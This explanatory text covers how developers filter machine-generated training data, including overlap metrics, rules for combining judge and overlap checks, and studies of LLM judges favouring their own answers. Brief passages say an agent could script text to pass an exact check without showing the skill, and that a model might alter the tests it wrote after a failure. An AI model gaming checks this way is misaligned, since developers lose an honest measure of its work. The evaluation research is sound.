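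Lists of required words have the same weakness. Suppose the probation classifier's developer requires every candidate to contain "veteran" and "probation", and the source text is "The veteran is on probation until June". The table compares four candidates with that source text.

| Candidate | What it tests | Jaccard | ROUGE-L F1 | Feature coverage | Token precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The veteran is not on probation" | Negation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
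| "A former soldier remains under court supervision until June" | Paraphrase | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| "The veteran is on academic probation until June" | A keyword in another sense | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| "Veteran, probation, June" | Keyword stuffing | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the paraphrase keeps the meaning of the source, yet it has the lowest score in every column. The academic probation example has the highest ROUGE-L, although it is about a student's grades, not a criminal sentence. The list of keywords isn't a sentence, but it has perfect scores for coverage and precision.

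A longer word list helps only partly. If the developer accepts "supervision" as a synonym for "probation", the list also matches notes about trainee doctors. Excluding the phrase "academic probation" removes one wrong sense, but notes about new employees on probation at work still match. And if the generator's prompt includes the required words, the generator can pass the check by inserting them anywhere.

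Feature checks are much more reliable when the feature concerns the text's form. *AutoSFT* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of AI agents to revise a training set over many rounds. When the set has too few examples of some constraint, one agent writes more. The constraint might be to repeat the instruction word for word and use no commas, and a program can check both parts exactly. *AutoSFT* also requires a separate review of each example's meaning. A language model must write the examples, because an agent could otherwise write a script that assembles text to pass the check without demonstrating the skill.

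Even an exact check doesn't show that an example will be useful. The student model's success rate at repeating instructions stayed near 40 percent for eight rounds, then rose to 75.6 percent in the ninth, when a batch of new examples entered the training set. Its success rate on a constraint about odd and even syllable counts was still zero after three batches of examples.

### Features in explanations

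When candidates give reasons for their answers, a program can compare the features those reasons mention. In *LLMs are One-Shot URL Classifiers and Explainers*, Rashid, Ranaweera and colleagues (2024) asked language models to judge whether web addresses were harmless or belonged to phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal information, and to explain each verdict. The datasets had no list of correct reasons, so they used another classifier, URLTran, as a stand-in. They trained it on thousands of labelled addresses and applied LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input mattered by making small changes to the input and observing how the classifier's output changes.

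A second prompt then extracted the parts of the address that the language model's explanation had treated as harmless or suspicious. For https://reciclatex.com/ES/cx/home, the model's signs of a harmless site were "com", "ES" and "https". LIME's list had those three plus "home" and "reciclatex". The two lists share three of five features, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.6. But the language model had counted "reciclatex", the site's own name, as a sign of phishing. Jaccard similarity gives this disagreement the same weight as one about "https".

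On three datasets, 72, 69 and 56 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's overlap scores were at least 0.5, compared with 6, 8 and 7 percent for the older LLaMA 2. GPT-4 Turbo also classified the addresses much more accurately, so the overlap score ranked the two models in the same order as accuracy did. However, part of the difference in overlap scores arose because LLaMA 2 often gave a verdict without reasons.

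The score also depends on how the program splits the text. For one address, GPT-4 Turbo named "drfone.wondershare.net", "ad" and "https", while LIME named "wondershare", "net", "https" and "ad". Rashid and colleagues split these features at punctuation, so four out of five matched, for a score of 0.8. If they had left the domain name whole, only two out of five would have matched, for a score of 0.4.

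Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's explanations may be wrong. Even if LIME identified URLTran's features correctly, the features themselves may be unreliable. After training on one of the datasets, URLTran had an F1 score of 0.99 on new addresses from that dataset but only 0.68 and 0.67 on the other two. Some of the features it used were probably quirks of how that dataset was made, and an explanation that sensibly ignored them would get a lower overlap score.

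### Support from a source

Token precision performs better than the hard cases might suggest, at least on ordinary model answers. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023) calls it K-Precision, where K is the knowledge given to the model. Four models answered questions that came with a relevant passage, and human annotators marked whether the passage supported each answer fully, partly or not at all. They marked 85 percent of the 544 answers as fully supported. The table gives the rank correlation of several automatic scores with the human verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

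| Automatic score | Correlation with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.55 |
| Token precision | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.24 |
| FaithCritic, a model trained to detect unsupported claims | 0.11 |
| F1 overlap with the passage | −0.10 |

Token precision, which is based on counting words, came close to GPT-4 and did far better than GPT-3.5, though even GPT-4's correlation was only moderate. Both judges date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how token precision compares with a current judge.

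F1 did badly because it also measures how much of the passage the answer covers. A ten-word answer taken entirely from a 200-word passage has a precision of 1.0 but a recall of about 0.05, which gives an F1 of about 0.10. Copying more of the passage would raise the score, even if answering the question didn't require it. Adlakha and colleagues used precision alone because an answer should come from its source but doesn't need to contain everything in it.

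The main weakness of token precision is that it misses small changes to a copied sentence. One passage gave a dragonfly's maximum speed as 22–34 miles per hour and its average cruising speed as 9.9. GPT-3.5 answered that the maximum was around 30 and the cruising speed about 10–15. Most of its words came from the passage, but the annotators marked the answer as only partly supported. Similarly, adding "not" to a 30-word answer lowers the score by about 0.03 at most, and doesn't lower it if the passage contains "not" elsewhere. Adlakha and colleagues found that partly supported answers typically took most of their words from the passage, while wholly unsupported ones tended to be short inventions, such as a bare date. These can share no words with the passage, so token precision catches them easily.

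Token precision can also be too low for good answers. When Adlakha and colleagues told the models to admit that a passage lacked the answer, Llama 2's average score fell by 12 percent. It often explained why it would not answer, and its explanation shared few words with the passage. A filter based on token precision could therefore remove examples meant to teach a student to admit ignorance.

An answer can also have the opposite fault of copying too much, and one that reproduces the whole passage still scores 1.0. Patel and colleagues' copying rule similarly protects against invented content, but it also limits how far an answer can explain or combine the document's contents.

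A later version of the metric checks claims instead of words. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) defines K-Precision as a yes-or-no test of whether the documents discuss every point in an answer. The test allows for paraphrase, and one invented claim fails an answer even if the rest is accurate. But counting words isn't enough to determine whether a document discusses a point, so the test loses much of the simplicity of word overlap.

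When a correct reference answer exists, recall is more useful than precision. A model might answer "One Direction are from London, England" when asked where the band is from, while the reference is simply "London, England". Exact match scores this answer 0, F1 scores it 0.5, and recall scores it 1.0 because it contains every word of the reference. For 1,200 answers, Adlakha and colleagues measured how well different scores correlated with human verdicts on correctness. The correlation was 0.60 for recall, 0.46 for ROUGE-L and 0.27 for exact match, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4. Of 448 answers that people had accepted but F1 had scored at 0.3 or below, 61 percent were merely more elaborate than the reference.

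Recall has a weakness too. It ignores negation, so "They are not from London, England" also scores 1.0. Adlakha and colleagues point this out but note that models tend to answer such questions with affirmative statements. Recall is therefore safer for marking ordinary answers than for filtering a dataset in which the developer deliberately asked for negations.

### Repeats of a test set

Developers also compare candidates with the benchmarks they will use to test the student. A generator may have been trained on those benchmarks and may reproduce their questions. If the copies enter the training set, the student can score well from memory, and developers will overestimate what it has learned.

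He et al. compare generated examples with their test sets using n-grams (sequences of *n* consecutive words). They also have the agent describe each missing skill without using the benchmark's wording, so that the new examples teach the skill rather than the test.

N-grams are better than ROUGE-L for finding copied test questions because the copied question may be only a small part of a candidate. If a 200-word candidate contains a 12-word test question, ROUGE-L F1 is 24/212, or about 0.11, which is too low to suggest copying. A search for shared eight-word sequences finds the copy. If *n* is too small, the search also flags unrelated questions that share a phrase such as "what is the capital of", but if *n* is too large, it misses copies in which the generator has changed one word in the middle.

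An exact match with a test set isn't always a leak. Wang and colleagues compared each of their 175 handwritten instructions with its closest match in two test sets, and the average ROUGE-L was low, at 0.21 and 0.34. One instruction was identical to a test instruction, but it was "answer the following question", and the questions that followed were quite different. A program that compares only instructions would flag this example, but comparing the questions as well could clear it.

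Paraphrased test questions are harder to catch. "Which planet is the hottest?" and "Name the world in our solar system with the highest surface temperature" ask for the same fact but share only the word "the". A candidate that rewords a test question this way passes any check for shared n-grams, and the student can still learn the answer from it.

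## Combining a judge score with an overlap score

A word count cannot tell whether an answer is true, and a judge that reads one candidate at a time cannot tell that the candidate nearly repeats another. Many pipelines therefore use both checks. The developer then needs a rule for candidates that pass one and fail the other. There are four common rules:

- Require both checks. This usually raises filter precision, because a bad candidate has to get past two checks. It lowers filter recall, because either check can reject a good candidate.
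- Accept a candidate that passes either check. Recall rises and precision usually falls.
- Add the two scores with weights and compare the total with a single threshold. Precision and recall then depend on the weights and the threshold.
- Run the cheap check first and the judge on what remains. This normally keeps the same candidates as requiring both, with fewer judge calls.

Here is an example with invented figures. A generator writes 10,000 candidates, of which 7,000 are good. The judge passes 90 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones, so it keeps 6,300 good and 900 bad candidates, for a precision of 87.5 percent. An overlap check passes 85 percent of the good candidates and 40 percent of the bad ones. The table assumes that the two checks make their errors independently.

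| Rule (invented figures) | Good kept | Bad kept | Precision | Recall | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6,300 | 900 | 87.5% | 90.0% | 10,000 |
| Overlap check alone | 5,950 | 1,200 | 83.2% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Require both | 5,355 | 360 | 93.7% | 76.5% | 10,000 |
| Accept either | 6,895 | 1,740 | 79.8% | 98.5% | 10,000 |
| Overlap check first, then judge | 5,355 | 360 | 93.7% | 76.5% | 7,150 |

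Compared with using the judge alone, requiring candidates to pass both checks removes another 540 bad candidates but loses another 945 good ones. That is a reasonable trade if new candidates are easy to generate. Accepting candidates that pass either check keeps almost every good one but nearly doubles the number of bad ones. It can also require fewer judge calls than the table suggests, because the judge only needs to read the 2,850 candidates that fail the overlap check.

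The hypothetical pass rates for the judge are close to some measured ones. *FALCON* (2026) describes a filter for generated pairs of an English question and a database query. On 181 pairs with human labels, its trained scoring model passed 93 percent of the correct pairs and 29 percent of the incorrect ones. The alternatives, which included Llama 3 70B as a prompted judge, had only one-ninth to one-eighth of the scoring model's recall.

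The table leaves out weighted addition because its effect depends on how the scores are distributed. If each check gives only a pass (1) or a fail (0), weighted addition is equivalent to a simpler rule. With weights of 0.6 for the judge and 0.4 for the overlap check, an example must pass both checks at a threshold of 0.7, only the judge's check at 0.5, and either check at 0.3.

When a filter combines graded scores in a weighted sum, a high score on one check can make up for a low score on the other, just as it can when a filter averages a judge's criteria. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, the keyword list "Veteran, probation, June", which has a feature coverage of 1.0, passes even if the judge gives it only 0.2 out of 1. If the judge gives nearly every candidate between 0.8 and 1.0 while overlap scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, the overlap check largely determines the ranking, even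 with equal weights. Rescaling both scores to the same spread fixes this. A weighted sum also always rewards a higher score, which is wrong for overlap with a source text, where a very low score suggests invention and a very high one suggests copying.

Checks that take little compute often run first, as they did in the Japanese finance project and in *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), a paper on machine-written comments. Samples that these checks reject never reach the judge, including any rejected by mistake. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested their CuratorKIT library on 184 samples, some with access keys, some with personal details, some with hostile language, and one clean batch. The check that takes the least compute, which looks for access keys and other credentials, ran first and rejected all 184. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count this as the sequence working as intended,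 but the check also rejected every clean sample.

CuratorKIT's check for toxic language handles uncertain cases better. A small classifier scores each sample, and by default the program accepts those below 0.1 and rejects those above 0.5. Only the samples in between, where the classifier's score is least informative, go to an LLM judge, if the developer has turned that option on.

Order also matters when the overlap check removes near-copies, because whether it keeps a candidate depends on which ones it has already kept. Suppose two notes have almost the same wording, and the one that comes first has the wrong label. If the overlap check runs first, it keeps that note and drops the correct one. The judge then rejects the mislabeled note, so neither remains. Running the judge first would have saved the correct note but would have required more judge calls.

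### When both checks make the same mistakes

Each check multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by the share of good candidates it passes, divided by the share of bad ones it passes. In the example, the ratio starts at 7 to 3. The judge multiplies it by 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, which gives 7 to 1. An independent overlap check then multiplies it by 0.85 / 0.40 = 2.125, which gives about 14.9 to 1, or a precision of 93.7 percent.

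However, the overlap check's effect on precision depends on the shares of good and bad candidates it passes among those the judge has already passed. Suppose it passes 80 percent of the 900 bad candidates that the judge passed. It can still pass only 40 percent of all bad candidates if it passes 480 of the other 2,100. If it still passes 85 percent of the good candidates, it multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by only 0.85 / 0.80, or about 1.06, and precision is 88.1 percent. The overlap check then removes 945 good candidates along with 180 bad ones. If it passed 85 percent of the bad candidates that the judge passed, precision would not change, and at any higher rate precision would fall.

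So a second check helps to the extent that it makes mistakes on different items from the first. A developer can't detect this by measuring each check's accuracy separately, because each check's overall accuracy is the same in both versions of the example.

Shared errors do less harm under the other rules. If the overlap check passes 80 percent of the bad candidates that the judge wrongly accepts, a filter that requires only one of the two checks to pass keeps 1,380 bad candidates, compared with 1,740 if the errors were independent. Its precision is 83.3 percent instead of 79.8 percent. Shared errors on good candidates also help recall when the filter requires both checks to pass. If the overlap check rejected all 700 good candidates that the judge rejects, plus 350 others, the filter would keep 5,950 good candidates, compared with 5,355 if the errors were independent.

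Whether a judge and an overlap check make the same errors depends on the generator's mistakes. A keyword list scores well on feature coverage but should not score well with a judge. A copied sentence with a changed figure, like the answer about the dragonfly's speed, can pass both, especially if the judge does not have the source.

Adding a second language model as another judge may help less than its accuracy suggests. Researchers express the overlap between judges' errors as an effective number of judges, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence. A standard formula for *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is:

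effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore equivalent to 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6, independent judges. That is close to the 3.51 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports for ten judges with downloadable weights, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges, and that their combined verdict was not meaningfully better than that of the best single judge.

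These panels consisted of language models. An overlap score does not depend on a language model's judgment, so it could add more independent evidence than another judge would, but this would have to be measured on labelled candidates for each task.

How often two checks reject the same candidates doesn't by itself show whether both are needed. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), by the CuratorKIT team, studies two LLM checks. In the source check, a judge compared each answer's claims with the passage the generator had used. In the quality check, the same judge rated the question and answer without the passage. With the largest judge, the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of rejected samples was between 0.28 and 0.32. The paper concludes that the checks reject largely different samples and that both are necessary.

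Two checks can have a low Jaccard similarity and still be correlated. For the smallest generator, the source check rejected 25.7 percent of samples and the quality check rejected 50.7 percent. If the checks were independent, 13.0 percent of samples would fail both, but 18.4 percent did. Some excess is desirable because good checks should agree about bad samples. Identifying the errors they share requires knowing which samples are bad.

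Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted faults in about a fifth of the samples, so they knew those samples were bad. For the two larger generators, the checks together caught 82 to 90 percent of answers that contradicted the source. They caught only 24 to 42 percent of the faults planted in the questions, so most of these passed both checks.

Filtering had a small effect on the student models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on each version of the data and compared its answers with reference answers. With data from the smallest generator, ROUGE-L was 0.523 without filtering, about 0.537 with either check alone and 0.539 with both. The second check added very little, although the set filtered by the source check alone was larger than the set filtered by both. With data from the two larger generators, using both checks raised ROUGE-L by only 0.003, which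 may be noise.

A check that does not rely on a language model's opinion can provide more independent evidence. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training Meta's largest model on code it had generated did not help and could even make it worse. Meta's developers then built about a million coding dialogues in which a program checked the syntax of each solution and ran tests on it. When a solution failed, Llama 3 could revise it. A syntax checker does not share Llama's mistakes, but the tests might, because Llama wrote them and could change them after a failure. If it misread the problem, the solution and the tests could contain the same misreading.

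### A filter for notes on parole and probation

Synth-PPD, a dataset from October 2026, is an example of using an overlap check and a judge together. In *Large Language Model–Generated Synthetic Data for Parole and Probation Detection*, Mitra, Druhl and colleagues (2026) wanted to find patients on parole or probation in the medical records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Parole is early release from prison under supervision, and probation is court-ordered supervision instead of prison. The department has no database field for either, so the information appears only in free text, which privacy rules make hard to share.

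GPT-4o-mini wrote 10,014 short notes and labelled each one as parole, probation or unclear, as affirming or denying that status, and as current, past or future. It also gave a reason for its labels. A program then removed notes whose ROUGE-L similarity to another note exceeded 0.7, which left 8,266.

GPT-4.1 labelled the remaining notes independently, and a program rated how well the two sets of labels agreed.

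| Rating | Agreement between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They disagree on whether the note affirms the status | Rejected |
| 2 | They agree on that, but not on the type of supervision or the period | Rejected |
| 3 | They agree on everything except the period | Kept, with GPT-4.1's period |
| 4 | They agree on all three | Kept |

Experts reviewed examples from each rating and decided to keep notes rated 3 or 4, which left 7,579. The pipeline requires notes to pass both checks and runs the overlap check first, which avoided 1,748 calls to GPT-4.1. The judge answers the same labelling question as the generator instead of rating the note's quality, and the program treats agreement between the two as a sign of accuracy.

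Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they are related, and both of these models come from OpenAI's GPT family. For notes with a rating of 3, the pipeline also assumes that GPT-4.1 is right about the period.

The overlap check removed more than twice as many notes as the judge, and some that it removed may have been worth keeping. The remaining notes average 15 words, and the filter drops one of two notes of that length if they share as few as 11 words in the same order. It would have removed one note from any pair that differed only in a negation, like the two sentences about the veteran, but the final set still contains 1,900 notes that deny parole or probation, about a quarter of the total.

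Two experts reviewed 1,517 of the final notes and changed labels where necessary. Their labels matched the pipeline's 90.05 percent of the time, so they disagreed with the labels on about 150 notes that had passed both checks. The experts agreed with each other on 91 percent, which suggests that many of the disputed notes were hard to label. If the experts saw the existing labels, that could have raised the agreement. Because they did not systematically review the rejected notes, the filter's recall is unknown.

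Mitra and colleagues then tested several systems on 293 real notes. Of these, 92 were about parole, 84 were about probation, and 117 were about neither or were unclear. The simplest baseline searched for the words "parole" and "probation". A second baseline did the same but ignored a keyword if a negation came shortly before it. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes.

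| System | Synthetic test notes | Real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 50.61 | 76.51 |
| Keywords with a negation rule | 60.72 | 77.55 |
| Logistic regression trained on Synth-PPD | 89.88 | 55.70 |
| Clinical RoBERTa trained on Synth-PPD | 96.03 | 29.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B trained on Synth-PPD | 95.91 | 79.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on Synth-PPD | 96.07 | 81.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B without examples | 78.33 | 80.10 |
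| Llama 3.3 70B with 30 Synth-PPD examples in its prompt | 91.72 | 87.22 |

The keyword baselines did better on real notes partly because of how Mitra and colleagues chose the notes. They found at least half of them by running a system for detecting legal problems and then searching for the same two keywords, and left out notes with denials of being on parole or probation. A random sample of records would probably contain more cases that keywords handle badly, such as academic probation or a relative's parole.

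Even on these notes, the trained Llama 3.1 8B did better than the keyword baselines. It also scored slightly higher than Llama 3.3 70B with no examples in its prompt, but that difference was not statistically significant. Putting 30 of the synthetic notes in the 70B model's prompt gave the best result.

Clinical RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained on medical text, scored 96 on the synthetic notes and 30 on the real ones. Nearly all the synthetic notes are a single sentence, while the real ones average 729 words. Neither filter could have predicted the drop in score, because the filters check each note's wording and labels but don't compare the whole set with real records.

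These results show that the dataset was useful, but they don't show that filtering made it useful. The published paper does not report training a student on the original 10,014 notes, or on the 8,266 that remained before the judge's check. It does compare training on the full training set with training on half. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.13 on the real notes with half the data and 81.43 with all of it, while Qwen2.5 7B improved only from 77.40 to 79.38. The number of notes mattered a great deal for Llama, at least, so some of the 2,435 notes that the filters removed might have helped.

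### What a strict rule removes

The worked example treats all good candidates as equally likely to fail, but real filters tend to reject difficult ones more often. For Llama 3's coding data, Meta's developers had earlier versions of the model score each answer 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for style. They kept only answers that scored 1 on both. Benchmark results got worse at first, mainly because the rule removed too many answers to challenging prompts. The developers then revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until the answers passed, and this gave the best results.

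Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tried to repair rejected samples. If an answer failed the source check, the generator tried again with different settings or a stricter prompt. If it failed the quality check, the generator rewrote it to address the judge's main criticism. These repairs raised the number of accepted samples across the three generators from 14,047 to 19,940. About half of the samples that passed the source check after repair then failed the quality check.

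Repeated attempts also give bad candidates more chances to pass. Suppose the generator cannot answer a question correctly and the judge passes 30 percent of its wrong answers, as in the worked example. If the judge's errors are independent across attempts, the chance that at least one of five wrong answers passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. A filter that allows retries therefore needs a higher threshold, or a fresh check of the answers that passed only after several attempts.

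### Letting one check overrule the other

For most of its training data, Meta used the opposite rule and accepted an example if either of two scores was high. The first score came from a reward model, which learns from human preferences to predict how highly people would rate an answer. This score counted as high if it was in the top quarter. The second score came from a Llama 3 model, which rated general English examples on a three-point scale covering accuracy, instruction following and tone, and coding examples on a two-point scale covering bugs and the user's intention. Only the maximum score counted as high.

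The two scores often disagreed, and Meta reports that combining them gave the best recall on an internal test set. This was inevitable, because a filter that accepts anything either check accepts can't have lower recall than one check alone. The loss of precision matters more, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no figure for it.

The rule still makes sense when each check is very strict. If 70 percent of examples were good, as in the worked example, a reward model that accepts only the top quarter could keep at most 36 percent of the good ones. Also accepting examples that pass the other check would recover some of the rest. But both of Meta's scores come from language models, so a fluent but wrong answer could score highly on either.

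To choose among near-copies, Meta also grouped similar dialogues and sorted each group by quality multiplied by difficulty. It then went down each list, keeping a dialogue only if it was not too similar to those already kept. This avoids keeping a bad example just because it came first. Multiplying by difficulty also favours difficult examples. One with a quality of 2 and a difficulty of 3 scores 6 and ranks ahead of one with a quality of 3 and a difficulty of 1, which scores 3.

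O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) apply a similar rule to web text in *Deep Ignorance*, dropping a document only if two checks both flag it. They wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models whose weights anyone can download. The first check, which takes little compute, searched some 410 million web documents for terms from a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. The rest went to ModernBERT, a small language model that they had trained to recognise the unwanted material, and the filter dropped those that ModernBERT also flagged.

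This saves a lot of computation when unwanted documents are rare. The blocklist cleared 91.58 percent of the pre-training documents without using a model. Building the two-stage filter and applying it to all the data took 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model.

On labelled test documents, the blocklist flagged 98 percent of the unwanted ones, but only 44 to 58 percent of the documents it flagged were unwanted. These figures are the recall and precision for detecting unwanted text, so they are not comparable with the filter precision and recall in the worked example. The blocklist includes broad terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", and any article that mentioned both would go to the classifier.

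O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with different combinations of the two filtering stages. Training ended with a shorter phase on higher-quality text, which they could filter separately. The table shows average scores on questions related to biological threats, where lower is better, and on four general benchmarks, where higher is better.

| Main pre-training data | Final training phase | Threat-related questions | General benchmarks |
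|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 39.66 | 56.05 |
| Blocklist alone | Blocklist alone | 29.90 | 55.53 |
| Blocklist alone | Blocklist, then classifier | 30.38 | 57.88 |
| Blocklist, then classifier | Blocklist, then classifier | 30.50 | 57.37 |
| Blocklist, then classifier | Blocklist alone | 30.97 | 56.22 |

Using the blocklist alone removed the most threat-related knowledge but slightly lowered general performance. Adding the classifier in the final phase made the reduction only half a point smaller and raised the general score by more than two points. Most of that rise came from one benchmark, LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved, so the models in these rows differed in more than what the filter removed.

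The classifier's threshold strongly affected how much text the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues set a very low threshold, 0.0105, because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping unwanted ones. In the final phase, the two-stage filter removed 4.96 percent of documents, compared with 9.36 percent for the blocklist alone. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have removed only 2.02 percent.

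The same design is harder to use for checking the accuracy of generated data. Text about biological threats has a distinctive vocabulary, so a document without those words is probably harmless, but false answers have no distinctive vocabulary. The false statement "Mercury is the hottest planet" differs from the true statement "Venus is the hottest planet" only in the planet's name, and a list that flagged either name would also flag good answers. A word check can rule out some faults, such as an unwanted topic, but a judge would still have to read every candidate to check whether it is true.

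## Self-preference and preference for related models

In the two Japanese projects, gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers and then graded them. It may have given them higher scores than it would have given equally good answers from another model, a tendency researchers call self-preference. The answers compared have to be equally good because the model that writes the best answers should often pick its own.

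Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions (the figures are invented). Careful marking shows that the judge's answer is better on 70 questions and worse on 30. The judge picks its own answer 75 times, on 66 of the 70 questions where it deserves to win and 9 of the 30 where it doesn't. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express the bias as the undeserved wins minus the deserved wins that the judge missed:

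bias = (1 − *a*) × *h* − *a* × (1 − *g*)

Here *a* is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better. The judge picks its own answer with frequency *h* when that answer is worse and *g* when it is better. In the example, the bias is 0.30 × 0.30 − 0.70 × 0.057, or 0.05. If the judge had rejected nine of its better answers instead of four, the bias would have been zero, but it would still have picked nine of its worse answers. For filtering, *h* therefore matters most, since each worse answer the judge picks can put a bad example into the training set.

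### Rival explanations

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges seemed to favour their own answers, and called this self-enhancement bias. Early tests did not compare the judges' votes with correct answers, so a judge that preferred its own answers because they were better could have been counted as biased.

Two papers from 2024 proposed causes of self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng) found that models that were better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri) argued that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge can easily predict. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so favouring predictable text would look like self-preference even if the judge could not tell who wrote it.

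A reader discussing the Panickssery paper on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that a judge may prefer its own model's answers simply because it agrees with them, since two runs of one model reach the same answer more often than two different models do.

Each explanation predicts a different result if an experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
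|---|---|---|
| The judge's answer is better | Use questions with known solutions | The judge picks its own answer only when it is right |
| The judge can't tell which answer is right | Replace its wrong answer with another model's wrong answer | It picks both equally often |
| The judge agrees with the answer, whoever wrote it | Replace its wrong answer with another model's that reaches the same conclusion | It picks both equally often |
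| The judge recognises its own text | Reword the text until the judge can't identify it | The preference disappears |
| The judge likes familiar text | Show it other models' text that it finds just as predictable | It favours that text as much as its own |
| The judge reacts to a label | Keep the text and change only the stated author | The score follows the label |

Recognition and familiarity are hard to separate, because rewording a text makes it both harder to recognise and less predictable. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, recommend changing how predictable a text is while keeping its quality fixed. An experimenter could also ask the judge, in a separate prompt, who wrote each text. If predictable text scores higher even when the judge attributes it to another model, then the preference doesn't require recognition.

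### When the judge's own answer is wrong

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied self-preference using questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. Self-preference is harmful when the judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one.

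Even these cases may not show self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and so sometimes pick its own by chance. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this experiment and three others with a control for this. For each question the judge had got wrong, they also had it compare the correct answer with wrong answers from other models. They counted self-preference only to the extent that the judge chose its own wrong answers more often than the other models' wrong answers.

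The table shows some of the results. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and the news summaries come from the task that Panickssery and colleagues used. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
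| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured. Only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. The larger Qwen models still showed a clear self-preference on several tasks, but strong models make few mistakes and so provide few test cases. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B's result on MATH-500 comes from only 20 questions.

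Roytburg and colleagues also tried a stricter control, in which the other model had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but noisier. This suggests that the remaining preference does not come only from the judge agreeing with the answer.

The cause of a wrong verdict matters to someone running a filter mainly because it determines the remedy. Qwen 2.5 72B preferred its own wrong mathematics answer to a correct one more than half the time. An equally able judge from an unrelated family might avoid 20 percentage points of those errors, but it would probably still make the other 34. Fixing those would take a better judge or a reference answer.

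Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict does not reliably reduce self-preference either. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent when they applied their main control, and Qwen models often favoured themselves more after reasoning.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

Many generated examples answer open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for pairs of answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities. Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most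 0.25.

Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from the others. It judged each pair in both orders, and its own answer won only if it picked that answer both times. For a baseline, it also compared pairs of answers from other models, where the researchers had designated one answer in each pair as the target.

| Judge | Picked its own answer | Picked the target in the baseline | Difference, in points |
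|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. The quality of a model's answers did not predict how biased it was, so a developer can't assume that the model with the best answers will be the least biased judge.

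A judge with a self-preference near zero can still be inaccurate. Llama 3.2 3B almost never picked the same answer in both orders, so it had little chance to favour any model. On pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, it picked the better answer only 51 percent of the time. Three of the twenty models picked the better answer in at least 80 percent of such pairs and had a self-preference of less than 8 points in either direction.

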